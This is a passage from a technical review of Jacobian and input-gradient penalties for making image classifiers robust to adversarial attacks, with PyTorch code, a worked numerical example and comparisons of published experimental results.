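4. Average C‖vJ‖² over the batch, multiply by λ/2 and add the result to the loss.
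5. Backpropagate the total to the weights, through the forward pass and the recorded backward pass.
6. Update the weights.

In PyTorch this takes a few more lines than ordinary training:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def training_step(model, optimizer, x, y, weight=0.01):
    x = x.clone().requires_grad_(True)
    logits = model(x)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, y)

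    v = torch.randn_like(logits)
    v = v / v.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
    vJ, = torch.autograd.grad(logits, x, v, create_graph=True)
    penalty = logits.shape[1] * vJ.pow(2).sum() / len(x)

    optimizer.zero_grad()
    (loss + 0.5 * weight * penalty).backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

The argument `create_graph=True` makes PyTorch record the backward pass, which takes extra memory. Without this argument, PyTorch discards its record of the forward pass after computing vJ, and the later call to `backward` raises an error. Using `retain_graph=True` instead removes the error, but PyTorch then treats the penalty as a constant, so it has no effect on training. With batch normalisation in training mode, the penalty also includes each image's effect on the other images' logits.

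### One step on the example

For W₂ in the worked example, A is the identity and B is D₁W₁, whose rows are (1, 2), (3, −1) and (0, 0). Each entry of the gradient is the dot product of a row of J with a row of B. The first entry is (−2, 3)·(1, 2) = 4, and the whole gradient is [[4, −9, 0], [2, 20, 0]]. The last column is zero because the third unit is off.

A step of size 0.01 against this gradient changes W₂ to [[0.96, −0.91, 2], [−0.02, 1.8, 1]]. The table shows the effect of this step with W₁ fixed. The last column shows a different W₂ that gives the smallest possible J at x for the original logits.

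| | Before | After one penalty step | Smallest J with the same logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of J | (−2, 3) and (6, −2) | (−1.77, 2.83) and (5.38, −1.84) | (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 2) |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 53 | 43.5 | 8.5 |
| Logits | (1, 4) | (1.06, 3.54) | (1, 4) |
| Margin | 3 | 2.48 | 3 |
| Length of the row difference | 9.43 | 8.54 | 2.12 |
| First-order distance to the boundary | 0.318 | 0.290 | 1.414 |

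The penalty step cut the squared norm by 18% but moved the decision boundary closer to x, because the margin shrank by 17% while the row difference became only 9% shorter. Scaling down all of W₂ would also lower the norm but leave the distance from x to the boundary unchanged.

In the last column the logits stay the same, so the only way to shrink J is to turn its rows towards x. This increases the first-order distance more than fourfold, but the true distance is about 1.21 because the path to the nearest boundary leaves the linear region. The penalty therefore helps only when combined with a loss that maintains the margin.

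Cross-entropy maintains the margin if λ is small enough. With class 2 correct, a step of 0.01 on the loss alone raises the margin by 0.012, while the same step on the penalty lowers it by 0.52λ. These effects cancel at λ ≈ 0.024. With a larger λ, the margin falls at first, but the loss then opposes this drop more strongly, because its gradient with respect to the logits is 5.7 times as large at a margin of 1 as at a margin of 3.

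Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, make the same point with a bound. The distance to an error is at least the gap between the current loss and the loss at which errors begin, divided by the loss's Lipschitz constant, so shrinking both by the same factor leaves the bound unchanged. They give the example of an early defence, defensive distillation, one form of which shrinks the Jacobian by raising the softmax temperature. This divides the logits by a large number, which makes the probabilities nearly equal and so shrinks the gap too.

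### The choice of penalty and its cost

The table compares the main penalties. Their values are for the worked example, with class 2 correct, and omit the factor λ/2. The pass counts are for computing the penalty on one image, excluding the forward pass and the update.

| Penalty | Value at x | Extra passes | Double backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Frobenius norm | 53 | C backward | yes |
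| One random projection | 8 to 98, average 53 | 1 backward | yes |
| Squared spectral norm, 10 rounds | 49 | about 10 forward and 10 backward | avoidable |
| Squared length of the loss gradient | 0.200 | 1 backward | yes |
| Loss gradient by finite differences | 0.219 | 1 backward, 1 forward | no |
| Layer-wise, hidden layer only | 15 | none | no |
| Noise on x₁ only, per unit of variance | 40 | 1 forward | no |

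**Frobenius norm.** Computing the exact penalty takes one backward pass per class, which is impractical for 1,000 classes. Hoffman and colleagues estimated it with one random projection instead. Training then took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small convolutional network on MNIST, and at most about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With batches of 100 images, the estimate gave nearly the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty.

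The noise in the projection also affects the gradient, but it averages out. In the example, the gradient for W₂ is [[8, −18, 0], [0, 0, 0]] when v = (1, 0) and [[0, 0, 0], [4, 40, 0]] when v = (0, 1), and the average of the two is the exact gradient.

Penalising the gradient of the average output is not a substitute for penalising the full Jacobian, because the rows can partly cancel when averaged. In the example the two rows have lengths 3.61 and 6.32, but their average, (2, 0.5), has length 2.06. Rows of equal length that point in opposite directions would cancel completely. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) describes this problem in training an image generator against a critic, a network that gives each image many scores. Replacing the penalty on the average score with one on a random projection of the full Jacobian improved FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, from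 12.08 to 11.03. An approximate penalty that avoided double backpropagation gave 14.49.

A spectral-norm penalty targets only the direction that J stretches most. Sokolić and colleagues used the Frobenius norm instead, because the gradient of the spectral norm requires a singular value decomposition for every image. Roth and colleagues avoid the decomposition by finding the most-stretched direction u with power iteration. They then treat u as fixed and penalise the squared change in the logits between x and x + εu, which takes only ordinary backpropagation.

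For W₂ in the example, the gradient of half the squared spectral norm is [[0, −9.8, 0], [0, 19.6, 0]]. The first column is zero because a step along the top direction, (2, −1), does not change the first hidden unit, since 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0. The second column is close to the Frobenius gradient because the larger singular value contributes 49 of the 53 in the squared Frobenius norm.

The size of the loss-gradient penalty depends on the network's confidence. In the example, the gradient's squared length is 0.200 if class 2 is correct and 80.8 if class 1 is correct, so the penalty acts mainly on images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about. If class 2 is correct, doubling W₂ reduces the gradient's length from 0.447 to 0.047 without moving the decision boundary. Training can therefore lower this penalty without making the network more robust, by enlarging the logits of correctly classified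 images. The Frobenius penalty has a similar weakness, except that training lowers it by shrinking the logits.

**Finite differences.** Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation in three steps. They compute the loss gradient, rescale it to a direction d of length 1, and tell the program to treat d as a constant. The penalty is then

((loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h)²

with h = 0.01, and its gradient with respect to the weights takes one ordinary backward pass. In the example the ratio is 0.468, compared with an exact gradient length of 0.447, because the loss curves upwards along d. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful, since the penalty then also discourages the loss from rising faster than its gradient at x predicts.

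"Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness" reports that finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Training a CIFAR-10 network took 5.2 hours with the penalty, 2.1 hours without it, and 10.8 to 12.1 hours with seven-step adversarial training. Training an ImageNet network on four GPUs took about 33 hours with the penalty and 20 hours without it.

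For attacks with an ∞-norm limit, the method penalises the 1-norm of the gradient by setting d to the signs of the gradient's entries, divided by √N, where N is the number of inputs. The resulting penalty approximates the squared 1-norm divided by N, so for a 3,072-input CIFAR-10 image, a given penalty weight is equivalent to a weight 3,072 times smaller on the squared 1-norm itself.

**Layer-wise substitutes.** Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed in 2014 to penalise each layer's Jacobian separately, which avoids computing the product of all the layers' Jacobians. A recent version, from *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026), sums over all units the squared slope of the unit's activation function times the squared length of its row of weights. For a ReLU layer, this is weight decay on the units that are on. The penalty for the example's hidden layer is 5 + 10 = 15. The program can compute the penalty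 during the forward pass.

A layer-wise penalty does not account for how the layers combine. Swapping the first two columns of W₂ in the example leaves every layer's norm the same, but the squared norm of J falls from 53 to 33. Sokolić and colleagues use a shortcut that keeps part of this information. For each layer, they penalise the derivative of one randomly chosen output with respect to the layer's input, and ignore how that input depends on x.

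Martnishn compared six regularisation options in 960 training runs of small fully connected networks on image, text, tabular and heart-signal data. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with the layer-wise penalty, 76.55% with dropout, 76.36% with a loss-gradient penalty and 76.27% with no regularisation. The difference between the layer-wise penalty and dropout was not statistically significant. The study did not test the networks against adversarial attacks.

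**Chosen directions.** Sometimes the output should stay the same under only certain changes to the input. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) adds noise along selected directions during training and penalises the squared change in the logits. For small noise, the expected penalty is the sum, over input coordinates, of each coordinate's noise variance times the squared length of its column of J. Noise on x₁ alone therefore penalises only the first column, whose squared length is 40 in the example.

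They applied this to shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one test, they coloured MNIST digits so that colour usually matched the label in the training data, then reversed the match in the test data. Their method adds the noise to the compressed code of an autoencoder, with the most noise on the entries that correlate most with the label. Accuracy on the reversed data rose from about 10% to between 65% and 70%. Adding equal noise to every entry did not help.

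The method assumes that the shortcut correlates more strongly with the label than the genuine features do, and that the autoencoder gives the shortcut its own entry. When colour carried no information about the label, the method lowered ordinary test accuracy from 74.4% to 68.8%.

### Why ReLU makes the penalty hard to optimise

The weights affect J both through the matrix product and by helping determine which units are on. ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. Double backpropagation therefore accounts for the weights' effect through the matrix product but not for their effect on which units are on.

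Gradient descent on the penalty never adjusts the biases in a ReLU network, even though they can change the size of the Jacobian. If we add a bias b to the third hidden unit of the example, its pre-activation at x becomes b − 1. The squared norm of J is then 53 for every b below 1 and 78 for every b above 1, and its derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides of the jump.

The penalty also gives no gradient for the weights into and out of a unit that is off. In the example, the third unit is off at x but creates the steepest linear region, which begins only 0.45 away. One penalty step at x lowers the spectral norm in that region from 8.68 to 8.17, but only because the region shares the other two units with the region around x. Training on many images helps, because a unit that is off for one image may be on for another.

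Smooth activation functions avoid this problem because their slope varies with the pre-activation. For example, the softplus function, ln(1 + eᵃ), has a slope of 0.27 at a = −1, and that slope changes at a rate of 0.20, so the penalty can push the pre-activation down. Sharper versions of softplus are closer to ReLU, but their second derivative is concentrated in a narrower, taller peak, so the problem returns. Finite differences include the effect of units that switch on between x and x + hd, but this helps only a little with ReLU because few units do so when h = 0.01.

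### Penalty weight, learning rate and optimiser

Published penalty weights cover a wide range:

| Source | Penalty | Weight | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Frobenius norm | 0.01 | small convolutional, MNIST |
| Roth and colleagues | spectral norm | 0.03 | seven-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
| Roth and colleagues | spectral norm | 0.3 | wide residual, CIFAR-10 |
| Finlay and Oberman | loss gradient | 0.1 and 1 | residual, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
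| Martnishn | layer-wise | 0.0032 | small fully connected |
| Li and colleagues | Frobenius norm | 0.0075 | critic of an image generator |

These numbers are not comparable because the definitions differ. Li and colleagues divide the squared norm by the number of outputs. Roth and colleagues penalise the change in the logits over a step of length 1.75, so their 0.03 corresponds to about 0.09 on the squared spectral norm. Finlay and Oberman write λ/2 in their objective but λ in their algorithm.

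The effect of a given penalty weight also depends on the units of the input. Hoffman and colleagues divide MNIST pixels by 0.3081, which makes the squared norm of J 10.5 times smaller than for raw pixels between 0 and 1. Their weight of 0.01 would therefore be equivalent to about 0.00095 for raw pixels.

A derivation by Finlay and Oberman can be used to choose a starting λ for a loss-gradient penalty. Suppose an attacker chooses a step length t to maximize the increase in loss minus t²/2δ. If the loss is linear with a gradient of length g, the best step length is δg and the maximum is (δ/2)g², which is the penalty with λ = δ. Setting the step length δg equal to ε gives λ = ε/g, a reasonable first guess for defending against steps of length ε, with g a typical gradient length. Curvature in the loss calls for a larger λ.

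From there, the weight has to be chosen by a search on validation data. Roth and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 30, each about three times the last. The norm of J is a poor guide in this search because, as the worked step shows, it can shrink while the boundary moves closer. Clean accuracy, combined with either the distance to the boundary or accuracy under attack, is a better criterion.

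A strong penalty also limits the learning rate. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the objective. For W₂ in the example, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss is 1.17, which allows steps of up to 1.7. The curvature of the penalty is 10.2λ, so at λ = 1 the limit is below 0.2. The penalty also grows quickly with the weights, since doubling both matrices multiplies the squared norm by 16.

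Early in training, the penalty's gradients can therefore be large enough to outweigh those of the classification loss. One remedy is to start from a network that already classifies well, as Roth and colleagues did, and tune the learning rate and penalty weight λ together. Raising λ gradually from zero should have a similar effect.

Hoffman et al. and Sokolić et al. both used stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9. In their comparison with weight decay, Sokolić et al. trained for 120 passes through the data, starting with a learning rate of 0.01 and dividing it by ten every 40 passes. These settings worked, but they aren't evidence that other optimisers do worse. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. A noisy penalty gradient would increase that size and so slow learning from the loss, which is a reason to use larger batches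 or more projections with Adam.

### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

Adversarial training can act as a Jacobian penalty without computing one. To first order, training on one-step attacks penalises the loss gradient. Roth and colleagues prove a corresponding result for PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the perturbed input back to the nearest allowed point whenever it goes too far from x. PGD training is equivalent to penalising the p-to-q operator norm of J under these conditions:

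- All perturbations of p-norm up to ε stay inside the linear region that contains x.
- The attack maximises the q-norm of the change in the logits, and training adds this change to the ordinary loss.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each new perturbation has the full size ε and depends only on the latest gradient.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞.

Inside one linear region, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly Jδ. The largest change from a perturbation of size at most ε is therefore ε times the operator norm of J, so adversarial training and penalizing the operator norm have the same objective. Both also search for the perturbation by power iteration. Each round evaluates the network at x + δ, which changes the logits by Jδ, and then multiplies that change by Jᵀ in the backward pass.

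In the example, with p = q = 2 and ε = 0.4, a perturbation of (0.4, 0) changes the logits by (−0.8, 2.4). The backward pass and rescaling then give a perturbation along (0.912, −0.410), the same direction as in the first round of power iteration on J. The largest change in the logits is 0.4·7 = 2.8. At ε = 0.5 the disc extends into the steeper region, and some perturbations change the logits by 3.51, slightly more than the 3.5 predicted from J.

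The theorem equates the attack with power iteration, so the attack has the same weaknesses. For the example's ∞-to-1 norm, both can get stuck at 5 when the true value is 13.

A more important limitation is that the largest change in the logits need not change the prediction. Adding 10x₁ to both logits of the example turns the top singular direction almost exactly along x₁. Reaching the boundary in that direction takes a step of 0.37, while the shortest adversarial step is still 0.318. Most adversarial training uses cross-entropy, which avoids this problem but falls outside the theorem.

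Roth and colleagues also used cross-entropy attacks in their main experiments, so these test whether the equivalence holds approximately beyond the theorem's conditions. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in four ways and chose the penalty weights to give roughly the same accuracy on clean images as adversarial training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
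| Standard | 93.5% | large |
| PGD with a 2-norm limit | 83.6% | much smaller |
| Spectral norm of J at each image | 84.6% | much smaller |
| Spectral norms of the weight matrices | 81.5% | almost as large as with standard training |

The singular values come from 200 test images and their attacked versions. Penalising the weight matrices had little effect, probably because their norms give only a loose upper bound on the norm of J.

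Adversarial perturbations pointed mostly along the top singular directions, and steadily less along those with smaller singular values. This alignment also weakened as the perturbations grew and the network became less linear along them. In the standard network, the largest singular value rose sharply a short distance from the image. With PGD training or the per-image penalty, this value stayed low, and the linear approximation remained good up to about the perturbation size used in training. Both methods also enlarged the linear regions around test images, but not around random inputs.

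The two methods gave about the same accuracy under attack at every perturbation size tested, and the penalty on the weight matrices gave little protection. These results agree well with the theory, but a gap remains because the singular values and directions are for the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, whereas the theorem concerns the logits. The final weight matrix could stretch some of those directions more than others.

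Roth and colleagues also argue that a penalty on the loss gradient should protect less well against attacks that take repeated steps, because one backward pass is only the start of power iteration. In the two-class example, one pass is nearly enough, since the loss gradient lies along (8, −5), within about 5 degrees of the top singular direction. With many classes, the two directions can be much further apart.

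They also expect the Frobenius penalty to be weaker than the spectral one, since the Frobenius norm is only an upper bound on the largest singular value. They call the Frobenius norm the sum of the singular values, but it is the square root of the sum of their squares. The argument holds under either definition. They did not test it by training a network with a Frobenius penalty.

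## What Jacobian penalties achieve in experiments

A penalty can shrink the Jacobian a great deal without making the network much harder to fool, so the useful evidence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. A weak attack can make this number misleadingly high. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 91.7% of clean images and 94.5% of FGSM images, but only 0.01% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

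Clean accuracy matters too, because a network can gain robustness by losing accuracy. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a Jacobian of zero, and no attack can change its output, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

### Early results on small networks

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, trained networks normally, then added the unsquared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian as a penalty in a second phase of training. They justify the penalty with a lower bound on the first-order distance to the decision boundary, which is the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Frobenius norm. In the worked example, the bound is 3/(√2 · 7.28) ≈ 0.291, slightly below the true first-order distance of 0.318.

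Their main test was DeepFool. The table gives the average length of its perturbations as a percentage of the image's length, so a higher percentage means a more robust network.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST DeepFool | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.4% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.4% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
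| Penalty on row differences | 98.64% | 29.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.0% | 36.3% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The networks became more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the Jacobian penalty raised the DeepFool robustness figure from 0.61% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.2%.

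The penalty increases the distance to the boundary by a smaller factor than it reduces the norm. On MNIST it cut the average Frobenius norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, while the perturbations grew by a factor of only 1.66. Smaller margins probably explain some of the difference, as in the worked penalty step. The norm also rises on the way to the boundary, and it averaged 0.055 at the perturbed images.

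Increasing the penalty weight eventually stopped helping. On MNIST, raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered the DeepFool figure slightly, to 33.5%, and clean accuracy fell to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool figure peaked at 4.83% with a weight of 2, where clean accuracy was 86.3%.

The result for row differences is puzzling at first. This penalty, which Hein and Andriushchenko proposed, adds up the squared lengths of J_k − J_j over all pairs of classes. Only such differences affect the prediction, so one would expect it to beat the plain Frobenius norm. But the sum over all ordered pairs equals

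2C·‖J‖_F² − 2·‖sum of the rows‖²

which in the worked example is 4·53 − 2·17 = 178, or 89 for each order of the two classes. A network can make its rows add up to zero without changing any probability, by subtracting the average row from every row of its last weight matrix. The two penalties then differ only by a constant factor. The gap in the table therefore probably comes from the penalty weights, or from one penalty having a square root and the other not.

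The comparison with adversarial training is unfair. Jakubovitz and Giryes mixed DeepFool images into each training batch and reported the best proportion. When half the batch was perturbed, the MNIST network became easier to fool than one with no defence (18.7% against 20.7%). This suggests that their version of adversarial training was poor, since PGD training does far better. They did not test any network with PGD.

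Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested a different kind of attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes one pixel at a time by a large amount. On MNIST, the loss-gradient penalty protected against it better than the Jacobian penalty. They attribute this to the choice of norm. Changing n pixels by A each moves the image a Euclidean distance of √n·A, so a defence based on Euclidean distance resists large changes to a few pixels less well than small changes to many.

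Hoffman and colleagues applied their penalty throughout training, with a weight of 0.01 on both datasets. The norms below can be compared only within a column, because the two datasets use different pixel scales.

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
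| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty cut the Jacobian norm about thirtyfold on both datasets. This did not reduce accuracy on MNIST but lowered it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, where the penalty's weight had not been tuned. Weight decay alone achieved a good part of the reduction in the norm. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with dropout was the most accurate and had the largest Jacobian norm, so a smaller norm is not necessary for better accuracy on unseen data.

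The penalty improved clean accuracy about as much as the usual methods did. With 30 training digits per class, it raised accuracy from 90.4% to 91.3%, compared with 91.2% for weight decay, 91.6% for dropout and 92.7% for all three together. On digits from a different collection, from the US Postal Service, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, while weight decay raised it to 83.3%.

Hoffman and colleagues tested robustness with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses numerical optimisation to search for the shortest successful perturbation. On MNIST, the penalty alone protected better than adversarial training against both attacks. But the adversarial training was a weak baseline, because it used FGSM images with changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, while PGD could change each pixel by up to 32/255, more than twelve times as much.

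On CIFAR-10 the penalty helped against noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but results against PGD were mixed when they combined the penalty with adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which they had not tuned, failed to fool ResNet-18 on some images at any distance. A large enough change can turn any image into one of another class, so the curves for this network probably overstate its robustness. With those reservations, they report that a suitable penalty weight typically doubles the distance needed to fool a network without much loss of clean accuracy. That is close to the factor of 1.66 from the DeepFool tests on MNIST.

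Hoffman and colleagues' ImageNet results are preliminary, with a single ResNet-18 for each penalty weight. The penalty improved accuracy under both attacks but made no visible difference under white noise. They suspect the network was already robust to noise. This is plausible because, with 150,528 inputs, random noise small enough for the Jacobian to describe its effect would seldom change a prediction.

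None of this showed that a penalty could compete with good adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* compared double backpropagation with a method that trains the Jacobian to look like a natural image. Double backpropagation was less robust than that method, which was less robust to PGD attacks than seven-step PGD training. Modest tests also remained common. For example, *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) evaluated its defence on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and only seven steps of PGD.

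### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

By then most researchers regarded gradient penalties as much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, challenged this with a simple penalty, a modern network and a strong attack. Their network was a Swin-B, a vision transformer of medium size, which they took from a standard pretrained checkpoint and trained for another 100 passes through ImageNet. The objective was

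0.8 · loss + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖loss gradient‖₁

with ε = 4/255, where dividing by σ = 0.225 accounts for the normalised pixels. To first order, this is 0.8 times the loss under an attack of 1.5ε, or 6/255. Aiming at a larger attack than the one in the test leaves some room for curvature.

The experiments measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that needs no tuning. It combines several gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the network's outputs. Including the query-only attack helps because a network can have adversarial examples close to its inputs even when its gradients are uninformative. Adversarial training, too, started from a pretrained checkpoint, and it used three PGD steps per batch.

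| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time, without training on perturbed images. The two robust networks have nearly equal clean accuracy, so the comparison is fair in that respect, though both are more than six points below standard training. Adversarial training might do better at the two smaller attack sizes if it trained on attacks of those sizes. For larger attacks, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD and found that the gap between the two methods stayed below 10 points up to 32/255.

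A heavier penalty, with the two weights set to 0.6 and 1.4, narrowed the gap further by raising robust accuracy to 52.5%. However, clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, to below that of adversarial training.

The result also held up under the checks that had shown many earlier defences to be weak. Doubling the number of iterations in most of AutoAttack's components lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08. The penalised network's accuracy was 63.6% on adversarial images made for the adversarially trained network, and 54% after 100 steps of PGD on the penalised network itself. If the penalty had merely made the network's gradients useless to an attacker, the images made for the other network would probably have lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did.

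Training on FGSM images failed in the same setting. After 57 passes through the data, that network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. To first order, FGSM training and the gradient penalty minimise the same thing, so the failure must come from higher-order terms. FGSM training evaluates the loss only at the end of one large step. A network can lower the loss there by making it curve along the step, while the slope at the original image, which the penalty measures directly, stays steep.

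### Smooth activations and the earlier failures

Swin transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies its input a by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that this smoothness explained the transformers' success, and tested the idea on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network that normally uses ReLU.

They replaced ReLU in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or with SiLU, which is a·sigmoid(a). This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained the networks for three passes through the data, along with an unmodified ReLU version for comparison. Then they trained each one for 50 passes, either with the penalty or with PGD. Batch normalisation stayed in test mode throughout. Robust accuracy is again measured with AutoAttack at 4/255.

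| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing the activation from ReLU to GELU changed the results by 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. This is consistent with the penalty being hard to optimise, since adversarial training does not need double backpropagation.

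Earlier work had raised this concern about ReLU without measuring its effect. The new results show that in a smooth network, penalising the gradient at clean images is nearly as good as adversarial training. The penalty would be weak in any network if that gradient contained too little information about nearby images, so at least some of the earlier failures were failures of optimisation.

A penalised ReLU network may be able to do better than 6.8%. Its clean accuracy collapsed to 16.9%, so the penalty was far too strong, and a weaker one might have given better figures in both columns. The spectral penalty of Roth and colleagues, which roughly matched PGD training on CIFAR-10, also avoids part of the problem because its finite step captures some of the switching between units.

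Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that they needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a small initial learning rate of 0.00001, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. Without these, performance crashed even in smooth networks at the penalty weights needed to rival adversarial training. Older studies that used plain stochastic gradient descent may have had to use weaker penalties.

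On CIFAR-10 the penalty came almost as close to adversarial training. With an 18-layer ResNet and attacks of 8/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.6% with the penalty and 42.1% with three-step adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 77.7% with the penalty and 69.8% with adversarial training, so each method did better on one measure. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy looks low, though. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* reports a network trained with seven-step PGD that had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.9% under 20-step PGD. The three-step network had 48.9% under a longer version of PGD, so it was slightly more robust but 17.5 points less accurate on clean images.

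### Equal gradients, unequal robustness

Adversarial training shrinks the loss gradient about as much as the penalty does. On ImageNet, the 1-norm of the gradient averaged 3,892 for a standard Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one. For the adversarially trained network, it averaged 11 on images the network still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD and 76 on the others. Part of that difference comes only from confidence, since the loss gradient is large on images the network already gets wrong.

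The gradients of the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin networks had the same average Euclidean length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for standard training. The curvature of the loss at clean images was also almost the same. Yet their robust accuracy differs by 4.5 points, so neither the slope nor the curvature at clean images accounts for the gap.

The difference appears a short way from the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tracked the loss along the path PGD takes and found that its gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network. They also measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between randomly perturbed copies of an image, and found that this error was about 2.3 times as large with the penalty. They suggest that the penalised network may overfit to the clean images and be smooth mainly where the penalty was applied.

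Moving the penalty away from the clean images did not help much. Ten more passes through the data with the penalty on noisy images raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. Starting from the adversarially trained network, penalising the gradient at adversarial images gave a robust accuracy of 56.5% instead of 56.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In standard networks, the pixels with the largest derivatives tend to lie in flat parts of the image. The correlation between the logarithms of derivative size and edge strength was −0.45 in these networks and +0.56 in both robust networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a network to align the derivative of a likely class's logit with the edges of the image, without penalizing the derivative's size. This network had 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.8% clean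 accuracy.

That result is striking because the objective does not include the norm, although the norm may still have fallen as a side effect. The method is sensitive to which quantity is aligned with the edges. Aligning the loss gradient did not work, and aligning absolute derivatives produced gradients that followed the edges but flipped sign from pixel to pixel, which gave no robustness.

### The 2-to-∞ penalty

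More recently, Tsyganov and colleagues used their TwINEst estimator to penalise the squared 2-to-∞ norm of the Jacobian, and compared this with penalties on three other norms. They trained a 16-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and averaged the results over three runs.

They write the Jacobian with one row per input and one column per class, which is the transpose of J as defined here. The longest row of their matrix is therefore the longest column of J, and the penalty limits the effect of the single input value that most affects the logits. In the worked example, the longest row and the longest column of J both have length √40, but in general the two lengths differ.

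| Penalty | CIFAR-100 clean | FGSM | PGD | TinyImageNet clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 24.4% | 11.7% | 57.8% | 30.4% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius | 75.7% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 58.6% | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| Spectral | 75.7% | 23.3% | 11.3% | 57.4% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| ∞-norm | 75.8% | 23.7% | 11.1% | 57.1% | 29.6% | 19.7% |
| 2-to-∞ | 77.3% | 26.9% | 14.5% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 23.4% |

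The improvement in clean accuracy is the more convincing of the two results. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on each dataset, which is well outside the variation between runs on CIFAR-100 but less clearly so on TinyImageNet. Applying the penalty only once every 50 training steps still improved CIFAR-100 accuracy by up to one point and added almost nothing to the training time.

The evidence for robustness is weak. Attacks could change each pixel by only 2/255, and PGD took two steps, yet the best CIFAR-100 network misclassified 85% of the attacked images. More steps would probably lower every accuracy in the PGD columns. The comparison includes no adversarially trained network. The other three penalties had little effect, whereas earlier studies found large effects, which suggests that these penalties were given low weights.

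The norm is also poorly matched to these attacks. FGSM and PGD as used here change every pixel a little, so their effect depends on all the columns of J, not just the longest. Attacks that change only a few pixels would be a better test of this penalty.

### The distance to adversarial training

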